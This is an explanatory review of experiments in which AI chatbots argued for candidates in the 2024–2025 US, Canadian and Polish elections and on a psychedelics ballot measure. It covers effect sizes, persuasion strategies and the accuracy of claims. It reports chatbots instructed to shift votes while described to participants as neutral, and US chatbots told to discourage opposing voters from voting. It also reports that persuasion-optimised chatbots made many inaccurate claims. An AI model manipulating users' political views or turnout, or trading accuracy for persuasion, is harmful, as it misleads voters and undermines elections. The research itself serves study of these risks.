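# Chatbot conversations and voter preferences: experiments in the US, Canadian and Polish elections

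## The experiments and how far preferences moved

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether AI chatbots can change people's preferences between real candidates. Almost 6,000 people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Afterwards, people whose chatbot had argued for one candidate and people whose chatbot had argued for the other were about 3 points apart on a 0 to 100 preference scale in the US, and about 10 points apart in Canada and Poland.

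Campaign research gave little reason to expect this. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Opinions of presidential candidates are particularly hard to change because most voters already hold firm ones. David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* study, told Scientific American that its findings go against the prevailing view that people's political opinions are exceedingly difficult to change. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer the particular objection a voter has just raised, and the question was whether that makes a difference.

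Earlier studies of AI persuasion had mostly tested written messages about issues rather than candidates. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, showed that text written by a language model could shift readers' attitudes to proposed policies, including polarized ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but no more so when the model tailored them to the reader. Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had 935 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with chatbots that had no instruction to persuade anyone. The chatbots leaned towards Biden anyway, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study did not test what would happen if chatbots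 were told to persuade. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which gave some reason to doubt that conversation adds much.

### How the experiments worked

The US experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, with 2,306 Americans from two online survey platforms, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Participants first rated their candidate preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump). They also rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 and said how they would vote if the election were that day.

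To set the topic, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to name either the policy issue that mattered most to them, from a list of 19, or the personal characteristic they cared about most in a candidate, such as integrity or competence. Participants wrote a few sentences on why it mattered and how they thought the candidates differed on it.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot, regardless of the participant's own preference. They included the participant's ratings, voting intention and written answers in the chatbot's instructions. They also instructed the chatbot to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based, and to open by acknowledging the participant's views. The participant and the chatbot exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes, and then the participant filled in the same ratings again.

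The US chatbot used three AI components. The first determined whether a web search would help, the second ran the search, and the third, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote the reply.

Lin and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They disclosed the persuasive aim only in the debriefing. (The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), instead describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.) Voters who know that a chatbot is partisan may well move less. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), a chatbot corrected people's misconceptions about economic policy, and a short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. Most of the effect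 remained despite the warning, so the label of neutrality is unlikely to explain most of the shift in preferences in the election experiments.

The Canadian and Polish experiments came after a reviewer criticised the first version of the paper for its focus on the US. According to the replies to reviewers in the journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the team chose these countries because both had prominent national elections coming up soon and team members knew them well. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney of the Liberals or Pierre Poilievre of the Conservatives before the vote of 28 April 2025. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one supporting the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki before the first round on 18 May. On the preference scale, 0 stood for Carney or Trzaskowski and 100 for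 Poilievre or Nawrocki.

The Canadian and Polish experiments mostly followed the US procedure, but every participant discussed a policy issue, and the researchers randomly varied the underlying model. They used GPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and Meta's Llama in Canada, and GPT and DeepSeek in Poland. The models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

Many participants in Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot with altered instructions, such as one that had to argue without facts. Only 766 Canadians and 523 Poles talked to the standard chatbot, the baseline condition. The headline figures for both countries come from these participants, so they are based on considerably fewer people than the full samples.

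Between 6% and 11% of participants dropped out. Lin and colleagues found no sign that people abandoned one candidate's chatbot more often than the other's, a difference that would have biased the comparison.

### Movement on the preference scale

The main result in each country is the difference in preference, after the conversation, between people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. The regressions adjust for each person's initial preference. The table gives the estimates with 95% confidence intervals, along with the corresponding differences in stated vote choice.

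| | US | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Met the standard chatbot | 2,306 | 766 | 523 |
| Between-group difference, 0–100 scale | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Gap in voting for Harris / Carney / Trzaskowski, percentage points | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Gap in voting for Trump / Poilievre / Nawrocki, percentage points | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

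In Canada, the gap between the two groups was about 10 points, but the average person moved only about half that far, because the groups moved in opposite directions. People who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot moved 4.6 points towards Carney on average, and people who talked with the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved 5.2 points towards Poilievre. These are before-after shifts, the change in a group's average from just before the conversation to just after it. If the groups had started level, these shifts would have left them 9.8 points apart, which is the between-group difference give or take the adjustment for starting positions. The results in Poland were similar, with shifts of 5.2 points in each direction.

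The difference between the groups is safer evidence that the chatbots had an effect than the before-after shift, because the election experiments had no group that skipped the political conversation. The before-after shift could therefore include some drift from answering the same question twice, although drift alone would be unlikely to push the two groups in opposite directions. The shift of about 5 points is more relevant to a campaign that wants to know what its own chatbot might achieve if nobody argued the other side. The 10-point gap is the difference between two similar voters who heard from opposite sides.

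News stories often reported that chatbots moved voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. This figure describes only opposing voters, the participants who initially preferred the candidate the chatbot argued against. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, for instance, described the result as movement towards people's less preferred candidate. The figure matches a passage in the peer review file, where the researchers report that the standard chatbot changed vote choice by roughly 10 percentage points among people who had been planning to vote for the other candidate. It is therefore a before-after change in that group's votes rather than in scale points, and its similarity to the between-group difference is a coincidence.

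The same passage compares this 10 with a figure of about 2 for the US. This exaggerates the difference between the countries because the US figure also includes supporters. In like-for-like comparisons, the table shows gaps of 2 to 3 percentage points in the US and 6 to 10 in the other two countries.

Opposing voters moved more than supporters on the preference scale in all three elections. This is partly because many participants started at 0 or 100, and someone who already gives Trump 100 cannot move further towards him.

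In the US, the between-group difference was larger when the conversation was about policy than when it was about the candidates' character. The regression coefficients imply differences of about 3.8 and 1.9 points, respectively.

### Stated votes and turnout

Vargiu and Nai, who had also reviewed the paper for *Nature*, objected to the preference scale. A score of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates equally, dislikes both, or doesn't care, and forcing a choice between two names might exaggerate the effect. The researchers replied in the peer review file that the vote question also offered third parties and several ways of not voting. Answers to that question shifted by similar amounts, as the table shows. The reply is reasonable, and it also addresses the worry that the chatbots only moved committed partisans from 100 to 98.

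In the US, people were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than before, and the pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 points for Trump. In Canada, the standard pro-Poilievre chatbot added 7.2 points for Poilievre. Polish participants also said how they would vote if Trzaskowski and Nawrocki met in a runoff, as they later did on 1 June. The gaps were larger for the runoff than for the first round, at 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. This may be because a runoff removes every other candidate, but the analysis was exploratory and the intervals are about 10 points wide.

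All of these are survey answers. According to the peer review file, the researchers debriefed everyone before election day to avoid influencing real votes, so nobody knows whether or how the participants voted.

The US chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opposing voters, for example by arguing that a single vote makes no difference or that abstaining can be a form of protest. The encouragement worked slightly. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot raised their likelihood of voting by 2.6 points out of 100, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one raised theirs by 2.4. The discouragement had no significant effect. Opposing voters' likelihood of voting rose by an average of 0.2 points in one group and 0.4 in the other.

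The median participant started at 100, so their stated likelihood of voting could fall but not rise. Among supporters who began below 100, the gap between those who talked to a chatbot favoring their candidate and those who talked to one favoring the opponent was larger, at 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. But the ceiling can't explain why opposing voters didn't become less likely to vote. At least in conversations like these, talking people out of voting seems to be harder than shifting their preference a little.

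In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues no longer had the chatbots discourage opposing voters from voting, and instead told them not to influence those voters' turnout. Encouraging supporters to vote had no significant effect in Canada. In Poland, it raised the likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski supporters by 4.4 points (1.0 to 7.8), compared with those who talked to the opposing chatbot, but had no detectable effect on Nawrocki supporters.

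### The Massachusetts ballot question

The largest effects came from the experiment on Massachusetts Question 4, a ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people took part. They rated their position on the measure from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and this rating determined which chatbots they could talk to. People between 20 and 80 talked to a chatbot arguing for yes or one arguing for no, chosen at random. Those below 20 talked to either a chatbot arguing for yes or a control chatbot, and those above 80 to either a chatbot arguing for no or the same control. The control chatbot tried to convince people that cats are better than dogs.

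In the middle group, people assigned to opposing chatbots ended 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5), a gap measured the same way as the election results above. If the two chatbots moved people about equally in opposite directions, each shifted them by around 11 points, roughly double the shifts in Canada and Poland. The figures for strong opponents and strong supporters instead compare one chatbot with a neutral conversation about cats. Strong opponents who heard the case for yes ended 14.8 points higher than those who had the neutral conversation (6.0 to 23.7), and strong supporters who heard the case for no ended 5.6 points lower (2.3 to 8.9).

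Opponents of psychedelics seemed easier to move than supporters, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had speculated about the difference in a draft and removed the passage for this reason. The group of strong opponents had only 99 people, about half of them controls.

The effect was fairly specific to the topic. Attitudes to legalising psychedelics in general shifted along with views on the ballot question. In the middle group, attitudes to legalising drugs overall also shifted, but by less. Views on cannabis did not change significantly in any group.

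### Why the US effect was smaller

Lin and colleagues favour the explanation that American voters already knew a lot about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so a few more facts changed little. The psychedelics result fits this explanation, since few people had spent years hearing about Question 4. The stability of American opinion fits it too. The regression on people's earlier ratings explains 94% of the variation in their later ratings in the US, compared with 80% in Canada and 79% in Poland. This comparison is only suggestive, because a sample with more people at the extremes would produce a higher percentage even if opinions were equally stable.

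Nobody has tested this explanation, and the researchers list two alternatives in the peer review file. Voters may have less room to move in a two-party contest than in a multi-party one. The American chatbots may also have been less persuasive because they tried to win over opposing voters while telling them not to bother voting. In one published example, a chatbot offers in a single sentence to explain why Trump suits the user's concerns about the Supreme Court and why the user's vote might not affect the outcome.

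The choice of topic explains some of the difference, since half the Americans discussed character and all the Canadians and Poles discussed policy. It can't explain most of it, because the American gap for policy conversations alone was still under 4 points. The three experiments differ in too many other ways (country, candidates, party system, instructions, models) for a comparison between them to show what explains the rest. Finding out would take an experiment within one country that varied how familiar the candidates were, or one that repeated the US design without the discouragement.

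## What made the chatbots persuasive

Lin and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the American conversations. They compiled a list of 27 persuasion strategies, including politeness, storytelling, stimulating anger, and offering evidence and facts. Fifteen came from a 2024 review by Luke Hewitt and colleagues of strategies that campaigns and researchers had tried. The team got the rest by asking OpenAI's o1 model how it would persuade voters. Two other language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, independently rated how much each conversation used each strategy.

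The researchers compared these ratings with how far people moved, using a lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little. People moved more when the chatbot was polite, gave evidence and responded to their own arguments. Negative messages and attempts to provoke anger were not associated with more movement. Responding to people's arguments was a strong predictor, and the first version of the paper emphasised personalisation.

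This analysis can't show what caused the persuasion, because the chatbot wrote its messages in reply to the participant. Someone who is open to changing their mind may write fuller answers, which give the chatbot more to respond to. Personalisation would then correlate with persuasion even if it had no effect. The researchers left rebutting objections off their list of strategies for a similar reason. How often a chatbot rebuts objections depends on how often the participant objects, and people who object a lot are probably harder to persuade.

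Another objection, from Vargiu and Nai, was that the analysis might only show that the chatbot had followed instructions. The researchers had told it to be polite and fact-based and had given it the participant's views. The Canadian and Polish experiments were partly an answer to these criticisms.

### Taking strategies away

In those two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to chatbots with altered instructions. In both countries, one version had to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument (the no-facts condition). The Polish experiment had two more versions. The non-personalised chatbot did not receive the participant's ratings or written answers, and had to give reasons that would appeal to anyone. The non-specific chatbot received the participant's details but no advice on how to persuade.

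The table shows the between-group difference in candidate preference for each version. The last column gives the change from the standard chatbot, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Country and chatbot | Between-group difference | Change from standard |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, standard | 10.0 | |
| Canada, no facts | 4.2 | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) |
| Poland, standard | 9.9 | |
| Poland, no facts | 2.2 | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
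| Poland, non-personalised | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Poland, non-specific | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

Without facts and argument, the chatbots' effect fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. The chatbot for Nawrocki produced no significant shift overall without facts, and Nawrocki's own supporters ended 3.3 points closer to Trzaskowski. Some of that movement may be a ceiling effect, since a supporter who starts at 100 can only move down.

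The results for stated votes are less clear. In Canada, the gap in voting for Poilievre fell from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9 when the chatbots could not use facts. The gap in voting for Carney also fell, from 8.4 to about 4.4, but this change was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes in first-round voting in Poland. All of these changes were in the expected direction, so the most likely reason some were not significant is that a yes-or-no vote is a coarser measure than a 100-point scale.

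Removing personalisation made no significant difference, which is surprising because personalisation was correlated with persuasion in the American analysis. The correlation was not strong in Canada or Poland, however. Perhaps personalisation matters more to American voters, or perhaps the American correlation was misleading. Removing personalisation in a US experiment would help show which is right, but Lin and colleagues didn't run one. The Polish result is also imprecise, and its interval is wide enough that personalisation could have contributed up to 6 of the 10 points.

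The non-specific chatbot's behaviour largely addresses Vargiu and Nai's point. It was given no advice on how to persuade, but it was still polite, personalised and full of facts. The only notable change was that it told fewer stories. So the models seem to use this style by default when asked to persuade a voter.

The comparisons between AI models are imprecise too. In Canada, the estimated between-group difference was 11.0 points for GPT, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for Llama. In Poland, it was 7.6 for GPT and 11.3 for DeepSeek. None of the differences between models was significant, but the intervals around them are 12 to 13 points wide, so the experiments could have missed a fairly large difference.

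One referee suggested another explanation, that people see a machine as more objective than a person. In the peer review file, the researchers reply that recent experiments presented the same kind of persuasion as coming from a human or an AI, and found no significant difference in how much people changed their views. Trust in AI still seems to matter somewhat, since in exploratory analyses participants who trusted AI more also changed their views more, although those with little trust changed theirs too.

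### What the no-facts comparison isolates

The no-facts instructions also barred the chatbot from using rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any reason-based strategy. The same referee wrote that this "reads as extremely lobotomizing". The referee also found it confusing that the chatbot was supposed to focus on the candidate's qualifications without using specific facts about them, and asked what an unspecific fact would be.

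The researchers answered that they had meant to suppress rational persuasion as a whole. They had modelled the instructions on an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was ineffective at talking people out of conspiracy theories without using evidence. They also added sample messages to show that the chatbot still produced coherent appeals. One compares Mark Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy.

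The samples show that the no-facts chatbot could still write sensible prose, but they don't separate facts from reasoning. According to the strategy ratings, the no-facts chatbots used much less evidence, but they also made fewer pre-emptive counter-arguments and asked fewer questions that prompted reflection. They told more stories and did more to build rapport and enthusiasm. The standard instructions told the chatbot to address concerns and counter-arguments, and the no-facts version left this out.

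The experiments compare a chatbot that argues its case with one that offers metaphors and warm sentiment. Arguing the case works much better, and because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is a causal result. It is unknown how much of the difference comes from the facts themselves. A chatbot that could reason and rebut but had no new information might have done nearly as well as the first or nearly as badly as the second.

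### A larger experiment on political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a companion study, tested many more ways of making a chatbot persuasive. Lin and Rand worked on both studies. The companion study included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

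Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages and could exchange up to ten. They averaged seven, over about nine minutes, although they would have received the same fee for stopping after two. The study had a control group with no persuasive conversation, so its effects measure persuasion in one direction and should be compared with the shifts of about 5 points in Canada and Poland rather than with the 10-point gaps. The average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points, more than those shifts, but opinions on policy issues are probably easier to change than preferences between candidates.

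Conversations persuaded people more than static messages did. In the UK, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their experiments were much smaller, so the UK result is the better guide, at least for conversations of this length.

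The table shows how much each further change to the chatbot added. The last column gives the size of the effect without the change.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use information, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) | 7.3 |
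| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Fine-tuning and the reward model are both forms of post-training, which is training done after a language model's initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The fine-tuning had no detectable effect on persuasion.

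The reward model, a second AI model that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, worked better. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large AI company. The gain was much smaller for commercial models, possibly because their drafts were similar and gave the reward model less to choose from.

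The 51% gain from post-training cited in the abstract is a maximum. The average gain from the reward model on the open models was 2.3 points on a base of 7.3, or about 32%.

The team randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight sets of instructions, including a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective set, which told it to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt. This matches the election experiments. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (listening sympathetically and sharing personal stories) did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although both have a good reputation among persuasion researchers. This doesn't show that they fail when people use them, since a story about a personal experience may well count for less when a chatbot tells it.

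Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. The models also differed in other ways, so this association may not be due to size alone. The evidence is most convincing for the open models, because the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among those models, the increase was 1.8 points. There was no reliable relationship among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were thought to be much larger. Changes developers make after the initial training seem to matter more than another tenfold increase in scale, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed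 between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Personalisation made the chatbots slightly more persuasive. The team tried putting the participant's views into the prompt, fine-tuning on personal data, and giving the reward model personal data. None of these added more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6). This is consistent with Hackenburg and Margetts, who found no gain from tailoring GPT-4's messages to the reader, because an effect this small is easy to miss without tens of thousands of participants. It is also consistent with the Polish result, because a gain of 0.4 points on each side would widen the gap between two opposing groups by less than 1 point, far too little for that experiment to detect.

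### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the common factor in most of the successful methods is information. They used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation, a number they call its information density. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the study, and for 75% among the commercial models.

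This is weaker evidence than the prompting result. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and telling a chatbot to concentrate on evidence also changes other things about its messages. The correlation across the eight sets of instructions was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true value could be almost anything above zero.

Information density also explains little of the gain from the reward model. On the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. Unless the added claims were unusually good, the reward model must have selected for something else, such as relevance or clarity.

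The extra information was often wrong. The team had another AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50 and counted as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other instructions and 62% when the model was instructed to use information. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share by 10 and 14 percentage points in two experiments. On the open models, the reward model reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points, while fine-tuning, which had not made them more persuasive, raised it by 5.

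These are mostly randomised comparisons, so the instructions and the reward model caused the loss of accuracy. They don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instructions to use information. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Among conversations with a similar number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were also no more persuasive. It seems more likely that accuracy falls because a chatbot instructed to make many claims starts to include bad ones.

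The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personalisation and post-training. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Do partisans discount unwelcome facts?

Many psychologists and political scientists would have expected facts to be unpersuasive. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people judge political information partly by whether it suits their side, so facts that favour the other side should have little effect. Appeals to identity, values or emotion should work better.

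Lin and colleagues regard their results as a refutation of these theories. In the peer review file, they call the power of unwelcome facts to change political attitudes "starkly inconsistent" with them. They note that the chatbots worked best on opposing voters and lost much of their effect without facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that their findings advance the debate.

The results rule out a strong version of the theory, in which partisans ignore unwelcome facts or become more entrenched when they hear them. But a defender could reply that the theory only requires people to discount such facts. A Trump supporter who moves 3 points after hearing a good case for Harris might have moved 10 without partisan bias, and the experiments didn't measure how far an unbiased person would have moved. The larger shifts among opposing voters don't settle this either, because a candidate's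 supporters had less room to move up the scale.

A defender of motivated reasoning could also argue that the setting gave participants little reason to defend their side, since they talked in private with a courteous chatbot that the researchers had described as neutral. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party made it noticeably less persuasive. Motivated reasoning would roughly predict this, but a sensible person would also be less persuaded by a source they learned was biased, so the result isn't strong evidence for the theory.

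I think the more serious problem for the defender comes from earlier research without chatbots.

 

Hackenburg and colleagues cite several experiments, including those in Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), in which new information shifted people's attitudes toward the position it supported, largely regardless of their earlier beliefs. If partisans heavily discounted unwelcome facts, the same information should have moved people on opposite sides by clearly different amounts.

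## How accurate the chatbots were, and why those backing right-leaning candidates did worse

Some of the chatbots' claims in the election experiments were wrong, even though Lin and colleagues had told the standard versions to be fact-based. The researchers had a separate AI model with web search, Perplexity's Sonar Huge, rate the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

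Most statements scored well for accuracy. The standard chatbots averaged about 81 in Canada and 79 in Poland, and the median score in the psychedelics experiment was 90. But in all three elections, the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate scored lower than the chatbot for the opponent, by the margins shown in the table. The figures for the separate versions in Canada and Poland are calculated from the regression coefficients.

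| Election and chatbot | Points by which the right-leaning candidate's chatbot scored lower |
|---|---|
| US | 22.5 |
| Canada, standard | 2.2 |
| Canada, no facts | 7.2 |
| Poland, standard | 6.3 |
| Poland, no facts | 5.2 |
| Poland, non-personalised | 11.7 |
| Poland, non-specific | 7.0 |

The accuracy gap was much larger in the US than in Canada or Poland. In Canada, it was 4.7 points (3.7 to 5.8) across both versions of the chatbot, but only about 2 points for the standard version, which is the fairer comparison with the US. Vargiu and Nai describe the claims for right-leaning candidates as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, which is fair for the US but overstates the difference in Canada.

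The American conversations about character explain little of this difference, since the coefficients imply a gap of about 18 points even in policy conversations, compared with 25 in conversations about character. All of these analyses were post hoc (not registered in advance).

### Checks on the American gap

The same pattern appeared across 12 models when the researchers tested whether the gap came from the particular system the Americans talked to. Each model wrote first replies to the opening texts of 400 American participants. The models included GPT-4o on its own, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama. Overall, replies arguing for Trump scored 48.7 points lower than replies arguing for Harris (44.9 to 52.5).

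This is more than twice the gap in the experiment itself, partly because first replies were the least accurate. According to the regression, the pro-Trump chatbot's score rose from about 53 in its first message to about 83 in its last, while the pro-Harris chatbot's rose from about 88 to 92, so the gap shrank from around 35 points to around 9. Nobody has established why, but later messages answered the participant's specific points, which may have led to narrower claims that are easier to get right.

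Web search may also have helped. The experiment's chatbot, which combined GPT-4o with web search, averaged 66 on first replies, compared with 54 for GPT-4o alone. But the chatbot searched through Perplexity, whose model also rated the replies, so some of this advantage could come from the two using the same sources.

In the psychedelics experiment, the accuracy of the chatbots arguing for yes and for no differed by 1 point, which was not significant. So arguing for one side of a political question doesn't by itself produce a gap in accuracy. But the ballot measure wasn't a contest between a left-wing and a right-wing politician, so the result is weak evidence about those contests.

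### What the rater measured

These accuracy results depend on how well the model rated the chatbots' claims. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed for an earlier study. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. The model's average correlation with the individual fact-checkers was 0.69, still slightly higher than their correlation with each other.

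The model was better at separating true articles from the rest when the fact-checkers agreed on a verdict. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 on the 114 articles they agreed on and 0.79 on the 93 they disagreed on. Campaign arguments probably have more in common with the articles they disagreed on. The test also used a different Perplexity model, Sonar Pro, and covered news articles rather than a chatbot's arguments for a candidate.

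A second test used the chatbots' own statements. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans rated how much they agreed with the rater's evaluations of 80 statements from the US experiment, with about 20 people judging each. The average score for every evaluation was on the agreeing side of the 6-point scale. The overall mean was 4.37, and the lowest average was 3.63, just above the midpoint of 3.5.

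This is decent evidence that the ratings weren't absurd or blatantly partisan. It is weaker than an independent check, because the panel members saw the verdict before giving their opinions, and people tend to go along with a confident explanation. An average across both parties can also be above the midpoint even when one party mostly disagrees.

The bigger problem is that the rater seems to have marked chatbots down for being one-sided, even when it hadn't checked their facts. In one published conversation about education, the pro-Trump chatbot argued that school choice would bring competition and innovation, and told the story of Diana Reyes of Las Vegas, whose son had benefited from a voucher. The rater gave this 20 out of 100, explaining that the paragraph was one-sided and left out criticisms of the policy. The explanation did not address whether Diana Reyes exists.

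The pro-Harris chatbot also received a 0, for a paragraph that praised Harris as transparent and principled, in contrast to Trump. According to the rater's explanation, the paragraph was subjective and heavily biased, "making it difficult to assess its factual accuracy". If so, it should have been left unscored. Other low ratings were for factual errors, such as the claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped by 2024.

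One of the journal's referees raised this problem during review, asking whether praise for Trump's handling of COVID would count as a factual claim or as a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check. In the peer review file, the researchers reply that factual claims underpin the statements about character, and that these are inaccurate "or at least could be interpreted as such", which concedes much of the referee's point.

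The results from the no-facts chatbots in Canada point to the same weakness. These chatbots scored about 5 points lower than the standard ones, and the gap between the two candidates' chatbots was about three times as wide. If the score measured only false statements, one would not expect these results from chatbots told to avoid specific facts. In Poland, however, removing facts made no significant difference to accuracy.

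The scores are not percentages of true claims, so a score of 53 doesn't mean that about half of what the chatbot wrote was false. The exact size of the American gap is also uncertain, because the rater may have marked down praise of Trump more readily than praise of Harris. The direction of the gap is more certain, because the gap was still about 18 points in policy conversations, which contain more checkable claims and less praise. Professional fact-checkers could settle the matter by picking out the checkable claims and rating them without knowing which chatbot had made them.

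### Possible explanations

Lin and colleagues describe the pro-Trump chatbot as "much more dishonest" than the pro-Harris one, but "dishonest" is an odd word for a system instructed to be fact-based. Vargiu and Nai instead suggest that the difference comes from imbalances in what the models "know". Language models learn from online text, and if the right-leaning part of it contains more false claims, a model arguing for a right-leaning candidate will repeat more of them.

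There is good evidence that right-leaning users share more misinformation. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Those who had shared pro-Trump hashtags posted far more links to low-quality news sites than those who had shared pro-Biden ones. This was true even when the researchers used only Republicans' judgements of which sites were low-quality. They found similar patterns in other datasets, covering 16 countries. (Rand worked on this study too, as did Gordon Pennycook, the other senior author of the election experiments.)

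This explanation fits the finding that models from many developers showed the same gap, since they presumably learned from much of the same text. But links on Twitter are not training data, and developers filter what they train on. Nobody has traced the chatbots' errors back to particular sources. It is also unclear why errors in the training text would produce a gap of 22 points in one country and 2 in another.

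The candidates themselves could explain the accuracy gap. A chatbot arguing for Trump has to defend his record and his statements, and fact-checkers have found many of those statements false. When the pro-Trump chatbot presented him as a man of integrity, the rater gave the claim a 0 and cited well-documented instances of his dishonesty. Even a chatbot with perfect information would have had trouble making that case accurately. This explanation fits the wider gap in conversations about character and the much smaller gap for Poilievre.

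The evidence is thin, however. The experiments covered three right-leaning candidates, each against a single opponent, and the American chatbot was designed differently from the others. Having the same model argue for a dozen Republicans and a dozen Democrats would help. If the gap were mostly about Trump, it would largely disappear for the other Republicans.

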